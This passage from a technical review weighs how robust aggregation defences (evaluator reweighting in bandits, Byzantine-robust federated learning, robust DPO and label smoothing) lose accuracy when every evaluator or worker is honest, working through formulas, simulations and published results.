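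s ≈ 0.5 × 0.60σ × √k = 0.30σ√k

After 500 checks, s is about 6.7σ. On a very large panel, the effective number of evaluators is the actual number times exp(−s²). That formula underestimates the effective number for a panel of ten, so the table gives approximate averages for that panel size.

| Noise of each evaluator, σ | Spread of log weights after 500 checks | Effective number of evaluators | Variance compared with the plain mean |
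|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 7 | 1.4 times |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | just under 2 | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 7.5 times |

With σ = 0.1, the weighted average is about as imprecise as the median of ten by the end of the run. With σ = 1, one evaluator typically holds about nine-tenths of the weight. In some runs a single evaluator holds nearly all of it, which makes the variance ten times that of the plain mean. That evaluator was lucky in the rounds the agent checked and is no better than the other nine.

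Ghasemi and Crowley's listed settings for the bandit test don't include a noise level, so it is unclear which row applies to their control. They varied the noise of the axiom and found that regret rose steadily with it. An imprecise axiom also makes honest evaluators' weights drift faster, because each check favours the evaluators who erred in the same direction as the axiom. If the axiom is as noisy as one evaluator, the spread after 500 checks rises from 6.7σ to about 8.4σ.

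### What the drift does to regret

The drift builds up slowly, while a bandit learner does most of its exploring early. In the earlier example with gaps of 0.5 and σ = 1, a learner tuned to the panel's noise needs only about seven trials of each inferior action, and it completes most of them within the first hundred rounds. By then it has made about ten checks, between five and six evaluators still count, and the variance, which was lower in earlier rounds, has risen by roughly 80 percent.

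The loss is larger when the learner still has much to learn late in the run. Suppose a designer adds a new action at round 4,000 that is 0.5 worse than the best one. With equal weights, the learner needs about 7 trials to reject it and loses 3.4 units, but with the weights near their final state, it needs about 50 trials and loses 25. Actions that are close in value have a similar effect, because the learner has to keep comparing them while the panel's average gets noisier.

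The control could easily have missed all this, because UCB1 with its usual constant hides differences in precision. Even if the weights had collapsed onto one evaluator with a noise variance of 1, the regret curve might have barely changed.

This also weakens the conclusion that the method does not penalise honest evaluators. The graph shows regret, which can stay low after most of the panel has lost its influence. The weights support the conclusion only if the noise is small. At σ = 0.05, about nine of the ten honest evaluators still have influence at the end of the run, but at σ = 1 most have lost it.

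The paper's theory doesn't rule this out. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that the biased evaluators' combined weight shrinks exponentially relative to the honest evaluators' combined weight, provided that biased scores are on average further from the axiom than honest ones. The proof treats the honest evaluators as one group, so it still holds if one of them ends up with the group's entire weight, and it doesn't apply to a panel with no biased evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley also describe every weight as falling to zero when all evaluators are biased. This conflicts with the rescaling, which makes the weights add up to 1 after every check, so at least one evaluator always keeps a substantial share.

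Persistent differences of opinion would make concentration on one evaluator more harmful, because that evaluator's views would permanently replace the panel's. The checks also may not select someone whose views are close to the truth on every action. They happen on random rounds, so late in a run nearly all of them test the evaluators on the action the learner already prefers.

### Slower and decaying learning rates

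By the same theory, the defence needs few checks. Suppose eight of ten evaluators are biased, and their scores are on average 1 unit further from the axiom than honest scores. The ratio of their combined weight to the honest evaluators' starts at 4 and is multiplied by exp(−0.5) at each check, so their share of the total weight falls to 1 percent after about 12 checks. A run of 5,000 rounds has about 500 checks, and the remaining 488 or so mostly move weight around among the honest evaluators.

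A smaller η reduces this drift but slows the response to bias. To keep nine effective evaluators through 500 checks at σ = 1, η would have to be about 0.025. The same biased majority would then keep more than 1 percent of the weight for about 240 checks. Ghasemi and Crowley tried η values of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 on biased panels. Recovery was slower at 0.1, and 2 was little better than 0.5. On an honest panel with σ = 0.1, an η of 2 would leave only about two effective evaluators after 500 checks, while an η of 0.1 would leave nearly all ten.

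Lower rates do not solve the problem if runs also get longer. Ghasemi and Crowley tested a simulated one-legged hopping robot with η = 0.05 over 50,000 steps and the same check probability. With a tenth of the rate and ten times as many checks, the spread on an honest panel would still reach about 2.1σ.

A decaying rate is a better compromise. If η is 0.5/√k at the k-th check, the spread after 500 checks is about 0.8σ, and a panel with σ = 1 keeps about six effective evaluators instead of 1.3. But suppressing the biased majority takes about 45 checks instead of 12, which adds about 330 rounds under biased influence at one check in ten rounds.

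Theorists often choose the rate to suit the length of the run. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a similar rule for workers who judge which of two answers people will prefer. After each period, the rule multiplies a worker's weight by 1 minus a constant times the worker's average squared error against the real outcomes. With a suitable constant, its regret is of order √T. The rule also gives workers a reason to be truthful, since doing so earns them the highest long-run reputation.

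Its purpose, however, is to find the most accurate worker. A rule that puts all its weight on one of ten equally good workers achieves this, but its variance is ten times that of the workers' mean. Regret guarantees for such rules are therefore little help in estimating how much accuracy they lose relative to averaging when every evaluator is honest.

### Floors, dead zones and averages

A weight floor guarantees every evaluator a minimum share of the weight, but a low floor hardly helps an honest panel. If each of ten evaluators keeps at least 1 percent and one has all the rest, the effective number of evaluators is only 1.2. A floor of 5 percent raises it to about 3, but if eight of the ten were biased, they would keep at least 40 percent of the weight. Capping the largest weight has the same drawback. With a cap of 20 percent, the two honest evaluators could hold at most 40 percent between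 them, leaving at least 60 percent to the eight biased ones.

A dead zone is a range of small discrepancies that the agent does not penalise. If the agent penalises only the part of a discrepancy beyond 2σ, the spread after 500 checks falls from 6.7σ to 1.2σ. Starting the penalty at 3σ reduces the spread to about 0.2σ, which leaves more than nine effective evaluators at σ = 1. However, a dead zone also slows the detection of modest bias. With σ = 1 and no dead zone, an evaluator whose scores are always 1 unit too high loses six-sevenths of their weight, relative to a typical honest evaluator, in about 11 checks. With a dead zone of 3σ, this takes about 500 checks.

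The designer can also base the weights on each evaluator's average discrepancy instead of the total. Chance differences in the totals grow as √k, but those in the averages shrink as 1/√k, so equally good evaluators end up with nearly equal weights. If the agent estimates each evaluator's noise variance from 500 checks and weights each evaluator by the inverse of that estimate, the estimates are off by about 6 percent, and the variance of the weighted average rises by only 0.4 percent.

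These weights protect less against bias. An evaluator whose bias is three times the noise still has a tenth of an honest evaluator's weight, and eight such evaluators on a panel of ten would hold 29 percent of the total weight. A designer could add a rule that excludes an evaluator once the checks show a clear bias. The signed difference between score and axiom is better evidence of bias than the absolute difference, because honest errors in opposite directions cancel out. Epistemic Source Alignment uses the absolute difference, so it penalises noise as well as bias.

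Dawid–Skene and its successors also estimate error rates instead of accumulating penalties. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates how often each rater gives each answer when a given answer is correct. In a simulation with 1,000 items, two human annotators and two language models as judges, the researchers added a rater who always answered A. The model learned this pattern exactly, and its average uncertainty about the items barely changed, from 0.8176 to 0.8177. Both runs used the same model, so the comparison shows that the model can limit the effect of one bad rater, but not how it compares with a simpler method when every rater is honest.

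### When honest evaluators differ in accuracy

Penalising noise can help if some honest evaluators are much noisier than others. On the earlier panel of five careful and five careless evaluators, the plain mean had a variance of 0.5 and the best weights gave 0.18. Under Epistemic Source Alignment with η = 0.5 and an exact axiom, the careless evaluators' combined weight falls below 1 percent after about six checks. At this stage the variance of the weighted average is below 0.3, so the defence does better than plain averaging.

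The gain doesn't last, because the weights of the five careful evaluators drift apart as well. After about 45 checks the variance is back at 0.5, and after 500 it is about 0.8. The defence would therefore appear to improve precision in a test of 200 rounds on this panel, but to reduce it in a test of 5,000 rounds. Stopping the weight updates early, or letting them decay, would keep much of the gain.

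Anand, Luo and Saha (2026), in *One Good Source is All You Need*, study honest sources with unequal noise in a bandit problem where the learner can consult only one source per round. In each round, their algorithm, SOAR, picks the action that could plausibly be the best and the source that could plausibly be the least noisy. Its regret has two main parts, ignoring logarithmic factors and some regret from preparation. The first is the regret a learner would have if it knew the least noisy source from the start. The second is the added regret from having to find that source. This second part is of order √(KΣσⱼ²), where K is the number of actions and the sum runs over the sources' noise variances, and it does not grow with the length of the run. For ten actions and ten sources with a variance of 1 each, it is about 10.

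They compare SOAR with a learner that identifies the best source before it starts to compare actions. If the sources are nearly equal, the first phase is long and achieves nothing, because any source would have worked. The extreme case is a panel of honest, equally skilled evaluators. SOAR avoids most of this waste by dropping a source only when the confidence intervals show that it is noisier than another. Chance differences like those that drive the drift in Epistemic Source Alignment would rarely cause SOAR to drop a source.

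SOAR's guarantee still requires a long preparation phase. For ten sources with errors of at most 1 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula asks for about 9,600 queries of each source even at a very lenient tolerance, far more than a 5,000-round run allows. In all the simulations, regret at first grew in a straight line because of the preparation. Anand and colleagues also tested SOAR on film ratings, using 15 reviewers who had rated the same 500 films. It soon relied mostly on the reviewer with the lowest variance and had much lower regret than either the two-phase learner or one that chose reviewers at random. (The variance may partly reflect how widely a reviewer spreads their scores, which is not the same as noise.)

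Relying on one evaluator makes sense here because the learner can't ask all of them. If ten evaluators scored every action, the best one alone would beat the plain mean only if that evaluator's noise variance were less than a tenth of the average across the ten. Weighting each score in inverse proportion to its evaluator's noise variance would do at least as well as either.

### Trust that depends on the situation

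Later in 2026, the same researchers replaced the multiplicative rule in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026), which considers evaluators who are truthful in some situations and biased in others. Their new method, CESA-LinUCB, gives each evaluator a trust score between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. Audits reveal whether the chosen action was good, and the method estimates the trust score from the share of audits that agreed with the evaluator's feedback.

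The trust scores do not have to add up to 1, so the learner can trust the whole panel at once, which should remove most of the drift. If ten equally noisy honest evaluators each agree with the audits 70 percent of the time, their trust scores should all settle near 0.7, and the weighted average is then very close to the plain mean. However, the learner counts each evaluator's score as 0.7 of an observation when it calculates its uncertainty, so it explores somewhat longer, as if it had seven evaluators instead of ten.

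The paper calls this loss the "price of distrust". Trusting a biased evaluator by mistake can mislead the learner in every round, but ignoring an honest one only reduces the amount of data. If the learner retains a fraction ρ of the honest feedback, its regret is of order d√(T/ρ), where d is the number of features that describe a situation. Retaining 70 percent raises this bound by about 20 percent, and retaining 10 percent, as when the learner gives all the weight to one evaluator out of ten, roughly triples it.

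The method also has a kind of dead zone, since it counts an evaluator as reliable if their bias stays below a set tolerance. The regret bound includes that tolerance multiplied by the number of rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, a tolerance of 0.01 can add up to 50 units of regret if evaluators exploit it fully, but it adds none if they are all unbiased.

The simulations had five actions and ten evaluators: two were honest, three were truthful in only half of the situations, and five praised every action. CESA-LinUCB ended with a regret of about 100, compared with more than 1,900 for a learner that used the median. Auditing 5 percent of rounds worked about as well as auditing all of them. Ghasemi and Crowley used this mix of evaluators throughout and did not repeat the zero-bias control, so any regret the new rule adds on an honest panel is still unmeasured. Nobody else appears to have replicated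 the original control either.

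## Distributed training with no attackers: the cost of suppressing honest disagreement

Researchers in distributed training have measured the loss that defences cause when there are no attackers. Their experiments include honest participants who really disagree, so they measure a loss that a simulation with unbiased, noisy evaluators leaves out.

In each round, every worker uses its own data to propose a change to the shared model. An undefended server averages the proposals, while a defended one combines them using a robust rule, often separately for each adjustable number in the model.

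Workers correspond to evaluators, so differences in their data correspond to legitimate differences of judgement. If one hospital treats mostly children and another treats mostly elderly patients, their proposals will differ even though both are right about their own patients. The goal is a model that does well on average across all honest workers.

Evaluator panels differ from distributed training in two ways. Evaluators on a panel usually judge the same output, while workers see only their own data. Every error in the combined proposal also changes a model, but a bandit learner loses reward only if the error changes which action looks best. If every evaluator rates action A above action B, A's median and trimmed mean are also higher, because A's lowest score is higher than B's lowest, A's second lowest is higher than B's second lowest, and so on. Suppressing disagreement can therefore reduce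 a bandit learner's reward only if some evaluators prefer the inferior action.

*Robust Federated Inference* (2025) studies a setting closer to a panel of evaluators, in which the server combines the workers' answers to a question instead of their proposed changes. For rules based on averaging, the error is small if the honest answers are similar or if one answer is much more probable than any other.

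### The least a defence can lose

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, asked how far a robust rule can stray from the plain mean when every worker is honest. They compare the squared distance between the two with the variance of the inputs. A rule tolerates f̂ bad inputs out of n if its error stays within a fixed multiple of the honest inputs' spread, whatever the f̂ others are. For any such rule, the worst-case ratio of squared error to variance is at least

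f̂ / (n − f̂)

Suppose two of ten honest evaluators give an action −50 and the other eight give it 0. The mean is −10. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 drops both scores of −50 and two of the zeros, and returns 0. Its squared error relative to the mean is 10², or 100. The variance of the scores is (2 × 40² + 8 × 10²)/10, or 400. The ratio of squared error to variance is 100/400, which equals 2/8.

No rule that tolerates two liars could do better on these scores. If the two evaluators who gave low scores were lying, the eight honest ones would agree exactly on 0, and the rule would have to return 0. It receives the same ten scores when every evaluator is honest, so it has to return 0 then too. Only outside information, such as a check against a trusted answer, could distinguish the two cases.

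The trimmed mean attains this bound, so its ratio never exceeds f̂/(n − f̂). The median of ten scores has a factor of 4/6, or 0.67. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs, has a factor of 1 for any number of inputs.

If honest views of an action have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trimmed mean of ten scores can be off by up to 3.3 points with f̂ = 1, 5 points with f̂ = 2 and 8.2 points with f̂ = 4. With f̂ = 2, the errors on two actions could lie in opposite directions, so a learner could settle on the worse action if the two actions are less than 10 points apart, but not if they are further apart.

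These worst cases require lopsided disagreement. If one dissenter gave −50 and the other +50, the mean and the trimmed mean would both be 0. With independent normal noise of variance 1, the average squared gap between the mean and a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 is only 0.013, the difference between their variances. The bound therefore poorly predicts the gap for a panel whose members differ only by chance.

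### Why more training does not remove the error

Random noise changes from round to round, so a long run can average much of it out. But workers with unusual data push the model in the same direction every round, and the defence removes their influence each time.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove this with a two-group example in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. In a version that matches the panel above, the model is a single number w. Two workers have the loss (w + 50)², which is lowest at w = −50. The other eight have the loss w², which is lowest at w = 0. The average loss is lowest at w = −10, where it is 400. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 discards the two dissenting proposals in every round, so training settles at w = 0, where the average loss is 500. Extra rounds or smaller steps only bring w closer to 0.

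The general result has the same form. If the variance of the honest workers' proposals is at most G², then on some problems the squared gradient of the average loss cannot fall below f̂G²/(n − f̂) in the long run. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which is zero at the best model. In the example, G² is 1,600 and the squared gradient at w = 0 is 400, which is again a quarter of G².

Noise can also leave a lasting error if it is lopsided and the server applies the defence to each noisy proposal. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) show in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that momentum removes this error. With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its recent proposals, so most of its noise cancels before the server compares that average with those of other workers.

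Ruan and colleagues tested this with 17 honest workers that trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. When the workers had similar data and computed each proposal from a single image, the robust rules did much worse than averaging if the workers didn't use momentum, and about as well if they did. When the workers had very different data and used 64 images per proposal, the robust rules did noticeably worse than averaging with or without momentum. A gap also remained when the workers trained a larger network on photographs. A system that collects repeated scores can apply the idea behind momentum by averaging each evaluator's scores for an action before taking the median across evaluators. This reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove lasting differences of opinion.

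Some disagreement disappears as the model improves. Workers may all favour the same best model and differ only in how large a change they propose on the way there. Their proposals then shrink towards zero together, and so does the gap between them. Ruan and colleagues describe this with a second constant, B², which measures how fast disagreement grows with the average proposal. If κ is the rule's factor, such as the 0.25 above, the lasting error is of order

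κG² / (1 − κB²)

Here G² covers only the disagreement that remains at the best model, so if G² is zero, there is no lasting error. Otherwise, B² amplifies that error. With κ = 0.25, a B² of 2 doubles the lasting error, and at a B² of 4 the guarantee fails.

### Measured losses on image recognition

Chen and colleagues measured the loss with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images equally among 16 workers, which together trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. For each number in the model, the server combined the workers' values with a trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values and averages the rest. They varied f̂ from 0, which is plain averaging, to 7, which leaves only the two middle values and so gives the median.

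The setting α controlled how much the workers' data differed. At α = 0.1, two images from the same worker belong to the same class about 55 percent of the time, so most workers have images from mainly one or two classes. At α = 1 the figure is 18 percent, and at α = 10 it is 11 percent, close to an even mix. All 16 workers were honest in half of the runs, and four of them sent random numbers in the other half. The table gives the percentage of test images the finished model classified correctly.

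| f̂ | No attackers, α = 10 | No attackers, α = 1 | No attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 1 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 78.76 | 65.61 | 10.01 | 10.11 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 79.45 | 77.31 | 62.28 | 10.00 | 10.04 | 12.85 |
| 2 | 79.63 | 77.13 | 53.01 | 9.85 | 10.00 | 9.17 |
| 3 | 78.28 | 76.76 | 51.87 | 25.70 | 23.98 | 11.46 |
| 4 | 77.93 | 76.80 | 48.47 | 75.80 | 74.19 | 54.58 |
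| 5 | 77.67 | 76.93 | 47.25 | 75.77 | 73.53 | 49.83 |
| 6 | 77.91 | 75.32 | 45.27 | 74.35 | 72.62 | 47.65 |
| 7 | 77.87 | 75.01 | 43.38 | 74.02 | 72.45 | 43.69 |

With no attackers and very different data, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points, from 65.61 to 43.38. With similar data, the same defence lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 80.24 to 77.87. The factor f̂/(n − f̂) is 7/9 in both cases, but it multiplies a much larger disagreement when the data are very different. Accuracy sometimes rises slightly as f̂ increases, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably due to chance.

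The largest single drop in the honest runs, more than 9 points, comes between f̂ = 1 and f̂ = 2 when the workers' data are very different (α = 0.1). In that setting, only a few of the 16 workers hold many images of any one class, so a rule that drops two values from each end can probably remove most of what the model would have learned about some classes.

Few panels of evaluators would be this divided, because most members would have to know only one or two of ten subjects. The columns for α = 1 and α = 10 are probably a better guide to ordinary differences of opinion. They show losses of 2 to 4 points at the highest tolerance, and about 1 point when the defence guards against a single attacker.

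### Setting the tolerance too low or too high

With four attackers, any tolerance (f̂) below 4 ruins the model. Models defended with f̂ of 1 or 2 reach about 10 percent accuracy, which is what guessing would achieve. Even at f̂ = 3, accuracy is only 11 to 26 percent. These attackers sent only random numbers. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge completely when f̂ is below the true number of attackers, f.

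When the tolerance f̂ is at least f, the lower bound on the worst-case ratio becomes f̂/(n − f − f̂), which is smallest when f̂ equals f. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend setting f̂ as close to f as possible. But guessing too low does much more harm than guessing too high. With four attackers and very different data, a tolerance one too low loses 43 points and a tolerance one too high loses 5. With similar data, the losses are 50 points and 0.03. A designer who is unsure of f therefore has good reason to guess high. If every evaluator is honest, however, setting f̂ to 4 loses 17 points with very different data and 2.3 with similar data.

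(At f̂ = 4 and α = 0.1, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none, 54.58 percent against 48.47. The attackers' random numbers probably took up many of the places at the extremes, so the rule discarded fewer honest values.)

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, describe f̂ as a contract between the designer of a defence and its user, who can rely on the defence only while there are no more than f̂ bad workers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* suggests choosing the tolerance by deciding how difficult an attack should be, since an attacker must control more than that share of the workers. It also recommends that developers who claim robustness disclose the share they chose.

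### Mixing proposals before combining them

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy called nearest-neighbour mixing. Before the server applies its robust rule, it replaces each proposal with the average of the n − f̂ proposals closest to it, counting the proposal itself. The mixed proposals are more alike, so the rule has less honest disagreement to suppress.

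In the bandit example from the first section, six evaluators give action A a 5, four give it a 10 and all ten give action B a 6, so a learner that uses the median wrongly prefers B. With f̂ = 2, mixing averages each score with its seven nearest neighbours. Each 5 becomes the average of six 5s and two 10s, or 6.25, and each 10 becomes the average of four 10s and four 5s, or 7.5. The median for A is then 6.25, which is above B's 6, so the learner prefers A. With f̂ = 3, the median for A is 5.7, and the learner prefers B again. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 gives A 6.67 with or without mixing, so a designer could also fix this case by choosing a milder rule.

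Mixing cannot improve on the bound of Yang and colleagues. If two scores are −50 and eight are 0, the nearest neighbours of each 0 are the seven other zeros. Each 0 therefore stays at 0 after mixing, and the median is still 0.

The theoretical guarantee is also of little use for small panels. Allouah and colleagues prove that adding mixing to a rule with factor κ brings the factor to at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1) when f̂ equals f. Chen and colleagues extend this to any f up to f̂, with a limit of 12f̂/(n − f) × (κ + 1). For the geometric median, when every worker is honest (f = 0), κ is 1 and the limit is 24f̂/n. This improves on the original factor only if there are more than 24 workers for each attacker the designer wants to tolerate. With ten workers and f̂ = 2, the limit is 4.8, nearly five times the factor without mixing.

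In practice mixing helped more than this suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using 17 workers with very different data, four of them malicious. Plain averaging with no malicious workers reached 98.0 percent accuracy. Of their five attacks, Mimic is the most relevant to an honest panel, because the malicious workers copy an honest one and so every proposal the server receives is one an honest worker might have sent. Under Mimic, mixing raised the median's accuracy from 64.0 to 97.4 percent, Krum's from 86.8 to 97.7, and the trimmed mean's from 89.8 to 96.0. The geometric median already reached 96.9 without mixing and gained little. These figures are the highest accuracies at any point in training, so they slightly overstate performance, but they suggest that mixing can recover most of the accuracy that a crude rule loses by suppressing honest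 disagreement.

Mixing takes extra computation because the server has to compare every proposal with every other. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) adds that such preliminary steps can lower the number of attackers a rule withstands. For example, bucketing, an earlier method, averages proposals in random groups and then applies the robust rule to the group averages. If a server puts ten evaluators into five pairs and takes the median of the pair averages, three liars in different pairs can control the result, whereas it would take at least five without the pairing.

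### Rules that keep most of the proposals

Because Krum keeps only one proposal, it can need up to n times as many steps as averaging when all n workers are honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues analysed two successors that keep more of the data. Multi-Krum averages the n − f̂ − 2 proposals with the closest neighbours. Multi-Bulyan applies multi-Krum repeatedly and then, for each number in the model, averages the values nearest the median. They calculated that, with no attackers, multi-Krum runs at (n − f̂ − 2)/n of the speed of averaging and multi-Bulyan at (n − 2f̂ − 2)/n.

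With 100 workers and f̂ = 5, where f̂ is the number of bad workers to guard against, multi-Krum runs at 93 percent of the speed of averaging and multi-Bulyan at 88 percent. With 39 workers and f̂ = 9, the figures are 72 and 49 percent. Multi-Bulyan needs at least 4f̂ + 3 workers, so a panel of ten could guard against only one bad evaluator, at 60 percent of the speed of averaging.

These formulas count how many proposals enter the average, which can overstate the loss for single scores. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 averages six of ten scores but keeps 88 percent of the precision. More importantly, the analysis assumes that all honest proposals come from the same distribution, in which case discarding some of them only slows training. When workers hold different data, a discarded proposal may contain information that no other worker has, and extra training steps do not recover it.

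Practitioners generally prefer multi-Krum to Krum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that training with multi-Krum converges despite f̂ bad workers if the honest proposals share one distribution. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) later gave the first limits on multi-Krum's worst-case factor, which also apply when honest proposals systematically differ. The analysis covers versions that keep up to n − f̂ proposals. For ten workers, two of them attackers, with f̂ = 2 and eight proposals kept, the paper places the factor between 1.33 and 4.43, compared with an upper limit of 7.8 for Krum.

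Those figures allow for attackers, so they are too loose to predict the loss on an honest panel. But the example behind the lower limit shows how multi-Krum can go wrong when all ten evaluators are honest. If two of them give −50, six give 0 and two give +49, the mean is −0.2 and a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 returns 0. Multi-Krum drops the two at −50, because they are slightly farther from their neighbours than the two at +49, and averages the other eight to return 12.25. Rules that discard whole evaluators by distance can therefore turn balanced disagreement into a one-sided error, which a trimmed mean avoids by dropping equal numbers from both ends.

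### When the plain mean protects better

The case for a defence assumes that a bad worker can send anything, but many real faults are milder. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers workers that follow the protocol but have wrong labels on their data, as when some users of an email system mark spam as legitimate. There is a limit to how far such a worker's proposal can be from the average of the honest ones. If the honest workers' data differ enough, their proposals are about as far from that average as the mislabelled worker's.

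Peng and colleagues prove that, in that case, the plain mean has the smallest lasting error of any practical rule, up to a constant factor. If δ is the share of poisoned workers, the squared error of the mean is of order δ² times the squared disagreement among honest workers. The bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when one worker in ten is poisoned and 6.25 when three in ten are.

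Their experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker relabelled every digit b as 9 − b. When each worker held a single class of images, the mean was the most accurate rule on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean failed with neural networks. When the workers' data differed moderately, the best robust rules matched or beat the mean. When their data were similar, a simple linear classifier was clearly less accurate with the mean than with the robust rules. For neural networks, most rules came close to the accuracy of averaging without an attack.

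A fixed scoring scale limits evaluators in much the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, one dishonest evaluator in ten can move the mean by at most 10 points. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 can also differ from the mean of an honest panel by at most 10 points. If nine evaluators give 100 and one gives 0, for example, the mean is 90 and the trimmed mean is 100. At f̂ = 2, both maximums are 20 points. On a bounded scale, the most a trimmed mean can distort an honest panel's average therefore equals the most that f̂ dishonest evaluators could distort the plain mean. A designer who expects strong, lopsided disagreement and only mild bias may do better with no defence.

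## Preference training of language models on clean labels

Honest disagreement is an especially hard problem for language models that learn from human preferences, because an evaluator's whole judgement of two answers is a single vote. If 70 percent of evaluators prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer answer B, nobody can tell from the votes alone whether the minority made mistakes or has different tastes.

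To collect such votes, developers show evaluators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate model to predict the votes and use its scores as rewards for the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method from 2023, adjusts the language model directly. It compares the model's probability of producing each answer, π, with the probability under a frozen copy from before preference training, π₀:

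m = β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

The margin m is positive if training has made A more likely relative to B. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. DPO treats σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) as the probability that an evaluator prefers A. A vote for A adds a loss of −ln σ(m), and a vote for B adds −ln σ(−m). If a share p of honest evaluators prefer A, the average loss is

−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m)

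The slope of this loss is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = p. With enough data, plain DPO therefore learns the true share p.

### When no votes are flipped

Many defences assume that errors or bad evaluators flip a fraction e of the votes. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, counts each vote as 1 − e votes for the chosen answer and e votes for the other. On average the model then learns a share of

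p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct in the opposite direction. Their method, robust DPO, counts each vote as (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) votes for the chosen answer and subtracts e/(1 − 2e) votes from the other. The model learns

(p − e)/(1 − 2e)

Robust DPO's correction is right if the assumed flips occur. With a true share of p = 0.7 and a flip rate of e = 0.2, flips reduce the observed share to 0.62, and (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 gives back 0.7. But if all the votes are honest, robust DPO raises the true 0.7 to 0.83, as if some of the minority had voted for B by mistake. Label smoothing lowers it to 0.62, which makes the majority look weaker than it is.

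| True share preferring A | Smoothing, e = 0.05 | Robust DPO, e = 0.05 | Smoothing, e = 0.2 | Robust DPO, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.556 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 1.17 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends values of e between 0.05 and 0.2 to cover most real annotation noise. At the low end of that range, a wrong guess changes the learned share by only a few points. Both defences distort how strongly the model favours A, but neither reverses a majority, so they wouldn't change the results of a learner that only had to pick the better of two answers.

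When honest evaluators nearly all agree on a pair, no finite margin minimises robust DPO's average loss. As p approaches 1 − e, the target share approaches 1 and the margin grows without limit. Above 1 − e, the target exceeds 1, which no probability can match, so the model can always lower the average loss by widening the margin. With e = 0.2, this applies to every pair on which more than 80 percent of evaluators agree. Such pairs are probably common. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) used 10,461 pairs with several annotators each, and the annotators were unanimous on 42 percent of them.

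Plain DPO has a milder form of this problem. Most datasets hold one vote per pair, so every pair looks unanimous and its margin m can keep growing. However, plain DPO's updates scale with 1 − σ(m), which shrinks as the model becomes confident. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to this factor and label smoothing subtracts e. With e = 0.2, robust DPO keeps increasing the margin with a factor of at least a third, however confident the model is, while label smoothing starts to reduce the margin once σ(m) passes 0.8. Developers usually stop after a pass or two over the data, which limits how large the margins get.

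The errors may not show up in a test, because DPO's objective differs from the usual measure of success. The objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Suppose β is 1, the two answers are equally likely at the start, and p is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. Plain DPO then produces A 70 percent of the time, label smoothing 62 percent and robust DPO 83 percent. Compared with plain DPO, label smoothing scores 0.015 lower on the full objective and robust DPO 0.047 lower. On reward alone, label smoothing scores 0.07 lower but robust DPO scores 0.11 higher.

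Published tests mostly report win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Win rates track reward alone more closely than they track the full objective. Robust DPO can therefore have a higher win rate than label smoothing when trained on honest votes, even though it infers preferences from those votes less accurately.

### Small tests without added flips

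Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in their main experiments. In one, which trained a model to write positive film reviews, robust DPO achieved an average reward of 0.99 despite the flipped labels, matching plain DPO on unflipped labels. They did not report robust DPO's results on unflipped labels, which would have directly measured how much reward it loses when every evaluator is honest. A small loss would have been hard to see anyway, because the scores were so close to the maximum.

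They also trained two models on Anthropic's dialogue dataset without flipping any labels. The dataset's true error rate is unknown. They chose e = 0.1 because it gave the best results of the four values they tried.

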